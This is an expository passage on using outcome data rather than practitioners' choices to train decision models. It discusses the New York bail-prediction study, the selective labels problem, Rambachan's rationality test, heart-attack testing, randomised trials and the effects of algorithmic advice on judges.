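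Predicting outcomes directly doesn't require inferring anyone's goals or beliefs. It can lead to better decisions than practitioners make if the records contain the outcome that matters and the action's effect on that outcome is known or can be estimated. Bail decisions come close to meeting both conditions.

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law requires judges to consider only whether the defendant would fail to appear in court. A person in jail can't skip a court date, so the judge only has to predict what the defendant would do if released.

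In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used 554,689 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. They trained a model on 80% of the cases to predict missed court dates from the defendant's charges, criminal record and age, then tested it on the rest. Judges had released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those missed a court date. But judges had also released almost half of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and 56% of those missed a court date.

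The judges might have knowingly released these people because they think jail is very harmful. They might also have seen something in court that isn't in the record. To find out whether the model would do better, the researchers needed to know what would have happened under different decisions.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes the main obstacle, which researchers call the selective labels problem. When a judge denies bail, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released, so the outcome, or "label", is known only for people who received one of the two decisions.

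A model can be far too optimistic if it learns only from the defendants judges chose to release. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine judges who detain young defendants with gang tattoos, which don't appear in the record. Suppose that 60 of 100 young defendants have no tattoos, and judges release them all. Of these, 10% miss court. The other 40 have tattoos and stay in jail, and 60% of them would have missed court. A model trained on the released defendants predicts a rate of 10% for all 100. If a court followed the model and released them all, 30% would miss court.

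The researchers' first solution avoids releasing anyone whom a judge detained. Judges in New York differ in leniency, but which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants on average. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of their defendants, so outcomes are known for most of their cases. The researchers started with the people these judges had released and used the model to choose which of them to detain. They then compared the results with those of stricter judges.

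The second most lenient fifth of judges detained an additional 6.6% of defendants. The table shows how much missed court dates would fall with that many additional detentions.

| How the additional people are chosen | Fall in missed court dates |
|---|---|
| By the judges themselves | 9.9% |
| By a model that copies judges' decisions | 13.4% |
| By a model that predicts missed court dates | 20.1% |

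The judges could have chosen all these people from the 12% of defendants rated riskiest by the model that predicted outcomes, but only a third came from that group.

This is the bail study's most direct comparison between learning from choices and learning from outcomes. The model trained to copy the judges' decisions beat the judges without using any data on missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained copies of individual judges, and these beat the real judges too, so the improvement didn't come only from pooling many people's opinions. Something missing from the record, such as the judge's mood or the defendant's manner, seems to have made decisions worse on average. Goldberg found the same pattern in psychologists' ratings.

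Removing this noise achieved about a third of the possible improvement in the table, or roughly half by the researchers' overall estimate. The rest required outcome data, probably because it depends on correcting mistakes that judges make consistently, which a model that copies their decisions would repeat.

The comparison would be unfair if the most lenient judges were unusually good at spotting danger signs missing from the record, because the people they released would then be safer than their records indicate. To check this, the researchers trained a model only on those people and used it to predict outcomes for the people whom stricter judges released. The predictions were about right, which is good evidence against this possibility.

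### Releasing people whom judges detained

A court would probably prefer a system that also releases some low-risk people, but this requires estimating how they would behave if released. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed they would act like similar people whom judges had released. On this assumption, ranking everyone by predicted risk could cut missed court dates by 24.7% with no change in the number of people in jail. It could instead reduce the share of defendants in jail from 26.4% to 15.4% without increasing missed court dates.

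They then made a much harsher assumption, that every person whom the most lenient judges detained would have missed court. The reduction in missed court dates shrank to about 14%, and the reduction in detentions to between 18% and 19%. The gains remain partly because most of them come from detaining high-risk people whom judges had released, and what those people did is on record.

The judges may also have had goals that the model did not account for. The model reduced re-arrests for violent crime by 15%, although it was trained only to predict missed court dates. It increased the share of people in jail who were Black or Hispanic from 88.9% to 90.1%. When the researchers required it not to increase the share of either group, it lost almost none of its advantage. In national data on 151,461 people charged with serious crimes in 40 large urban counties, some of them in New York City, the model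 could have cut crime by 18.8% with no change in releases.

These results are good evidence that judges misjudge risk, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a court used the model, because the simulations assume that judges would always follow it. If every judge detained a certain kind of defendant, the record would contain no outcomes for such people, so a false belief about them that all judges share could go unnoticed however many cases the researchers collected.

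### Whether any goal could justify the decisions

The bail study checked a few specific goals that judges might have. In 2024, the economist Ashesh Rambachan published a more general test of whether any preferences and private information could rationalise a set of decisions.

Suppose a judge predicts risk accurately from everything in the record and everything visible in court. We don't know how much the judge dislikes jailing people, so we don't know how high a defendant's risk has to be before the judge detains them. But whatever that threshold is, the judge will detain everyone above it and release everyone below it.

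Suppose two groups of defendants differ only in something that should matter to the judge as a sign of risk, such as the number of court dates they have missed. In the first group, half of the defendants the judge released failed to appear. Some of them had a risk of 50% or more, so the threshold must be at least 50%.

In the second group, the judge released 70 of 100 people, and 5 of them failed to appear. We can't observe what the other 30 would have done, but a more lenient judge who sees similar people released 95 of 100, and 12 failed to appear. Even if the 5 people the lenient judge jailed would all have failed to appear, that makes only 17 in every 100. Since 5 of the people the first judge released failed to appear, at most 12 of the 30 that judge jailed (40%) would have. At least some of these 30 had a risk of 40% or less, so the threshold can't be above 40%.

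No threshold can be both at least 50% and at most 40%, so at least some of the predictions must be wrong, however much this judge dislikes jail and whatever the judge noticed in court.

The conclusion assumes that the judge applies the same threshold to both groups. A judge who wanted to be stricter with the second group could have made the same decisions with perfect predictions. Resolving this ambiguity between beliefs and goals requires an assumption about goals, but a fairly modest one, because the researcher only has to name one characteristic that shouldn't affect what the judge wants. A judge whose predictions are mistaken can also pass the test by accident, since the mistakes won't always produce a contradiction.

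### Testing for heart attacks

In 2022, Ziad Obermeyer and Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the bail researchers, compared outcomes with choices in heart-attack testing. Doctors in an emergency department decide which patients to test, and this also creates a selective labels problem because the hospital has no test results for patients sent home untested.

Differences between doctors can help here, as they did with bail. In a made-up hospital, the weekday team tests 100 of every 1,000 patients with chest pain and finds 10 blocked arteries. The weekend team sees similar patients, tests 200 of every 1,000 and finds 18. The 100 additional tests found 8 blockages. Suppose 30 of those tests went to patients a model had ranked as high-risk and found 6 blockages, while the other 70 found 2. The weekday team is then missing patients it should test. If many of its tests go to patients with a very low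 predicted risk, it is also testing people it could send home.

Later heart attacks among untested patients are another clue to which of them had blockages, although the hospital's records will miss some patients who go to a different hospital or die without a diagnosis. Even if the hospital could predict perfectly who has a blockage, it would still need to know whether treatment helps before deciding what to do, whereas a court already knows that a person in jail can't skip a hearing.

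Doctors' beliefs can also get into a model trained on medical records, even if the model only predicts outcomes. *Behind the paper machine learning for patient risk stratification* gives the example of troponin, a blood test that doctors order when they suspect a heart attack. A model may learn that an order for the test predicts a later diagnosis. The prediction is accurate, but it mostly reflects the doctor's suspicion.

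This can account for much of a model's apparent skill. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* reports on models trained only on the charges for what clinicians did on a patient's first day in hospital. The models predicted death in hospital with a score of 0.89, on the same scale as the order recommendations, and came close to published models that used full medical records. They did much worse than specialised models when tested only on heart-attack patients, among whom the diagnosis can't help tell patients apart.

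Such a model is least useful when the doctor has a blind spot. A doctor who doesn't suspect a heart attack won't order the troponin test, and the model may then treat the missing test as a sign that the patient is safe. Developers can reduce this risk by using only information that exists before the doctor acts, such as age, symptoms and blood pressure on arrival.

### Running an experiment

A randomised experiment can show which treatment works better even if every practitioner is wrong about it, because it assigns treatments at random instead of relying on their judgment. But somebody has to doubt the common practice enough to test it, and the experiment needs enough patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point difference between treatments A and B at the usual 5% significance level, a hospital would need about 430 patients on each.

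An experiment can still lead to bad advice if it measures the wrong thing. Encainide and flecainide did suppress extra heartbeats, so a trial that measured only heartbeats would have supported their use. A short trial can miss slow harm, such as gradual poisoning from badly prepared cassava. A trial's results may also not apply to people unlike those who took part.

Advice needs to be tested in its own experiment, because people may ignore or misuse it. In a 1981 Philadelphia experiment with 16 judges and 1,920 cases, researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the judges guidelines based on predicted risk. Kleinberg and colleagues report that the judges who received the guidelines released more of the lowest-risk defendants and fewer of the highest-risk ones, and see this as a sign that the judges had not already been making the best decisions by their own standards.

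Judges may also follow an algorithm's advice because it protects their reputations if a released person commits a violent crime, even if it doesn't change what they believe about the defendant. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not in others. In cases that could have gone either way, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 50%, which fits this explanation.

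New records also become harder to interpret once people start following a model's advice. If a hospital retrains a recommender on orders from doctors who used it, the recommender will partly learn to copy its own earlier suggestions. The hospital could avoid this by withholding suggestions in a small random share of cases, which would also show whether the suggestions still improve patients' results.

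### Matching the advice to the data

The table shows what each kind of data can support. The last column matters most where practitioners agree, because the record then contains few cases that could prove them wrong.

| Data available | What they can show | Advice they support | Check for a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | What people usually do, with goals and beliefs mixed together | Remind people of common steps they may have forgotten | Look for trials of the most common choice, especially if almost nobody does anything else |
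| Choices and each practitioner's results | Who does better, if their cases are comparable | Try the habits that set the best apart, if their lead continues with new cases | List what the best and worst practitioners all do, because comparing them can't test it |
| Choices and an independently measured mechanism | Goals, if people's beliefs were accurate | Plan with the measured facts and a simple reward function | Tell some people the facts and see whether they choose differently; inspect the options with the largest unexplained bonuses or penalties |
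| Outcomes only for people who received one decision | Risk among those people | Change decisions for those people first, such as detaining someone whom judges would release | Use cases from the most lenient practitioners, and assume the worst about everyone they excluded |
| Outcomes for every option, and what the practitioner saw | The effect of each option on similar people | Recommend the option with the better results for that kind of person | Remove inputs that depend on practitioners' suspicions, and compare the result with a natural experiment |
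| A randomised trial | The average effect on the measured outcome | Recommend the better option to people like the participants | Measure the outcome people care about, for long enough to detect slow harm |
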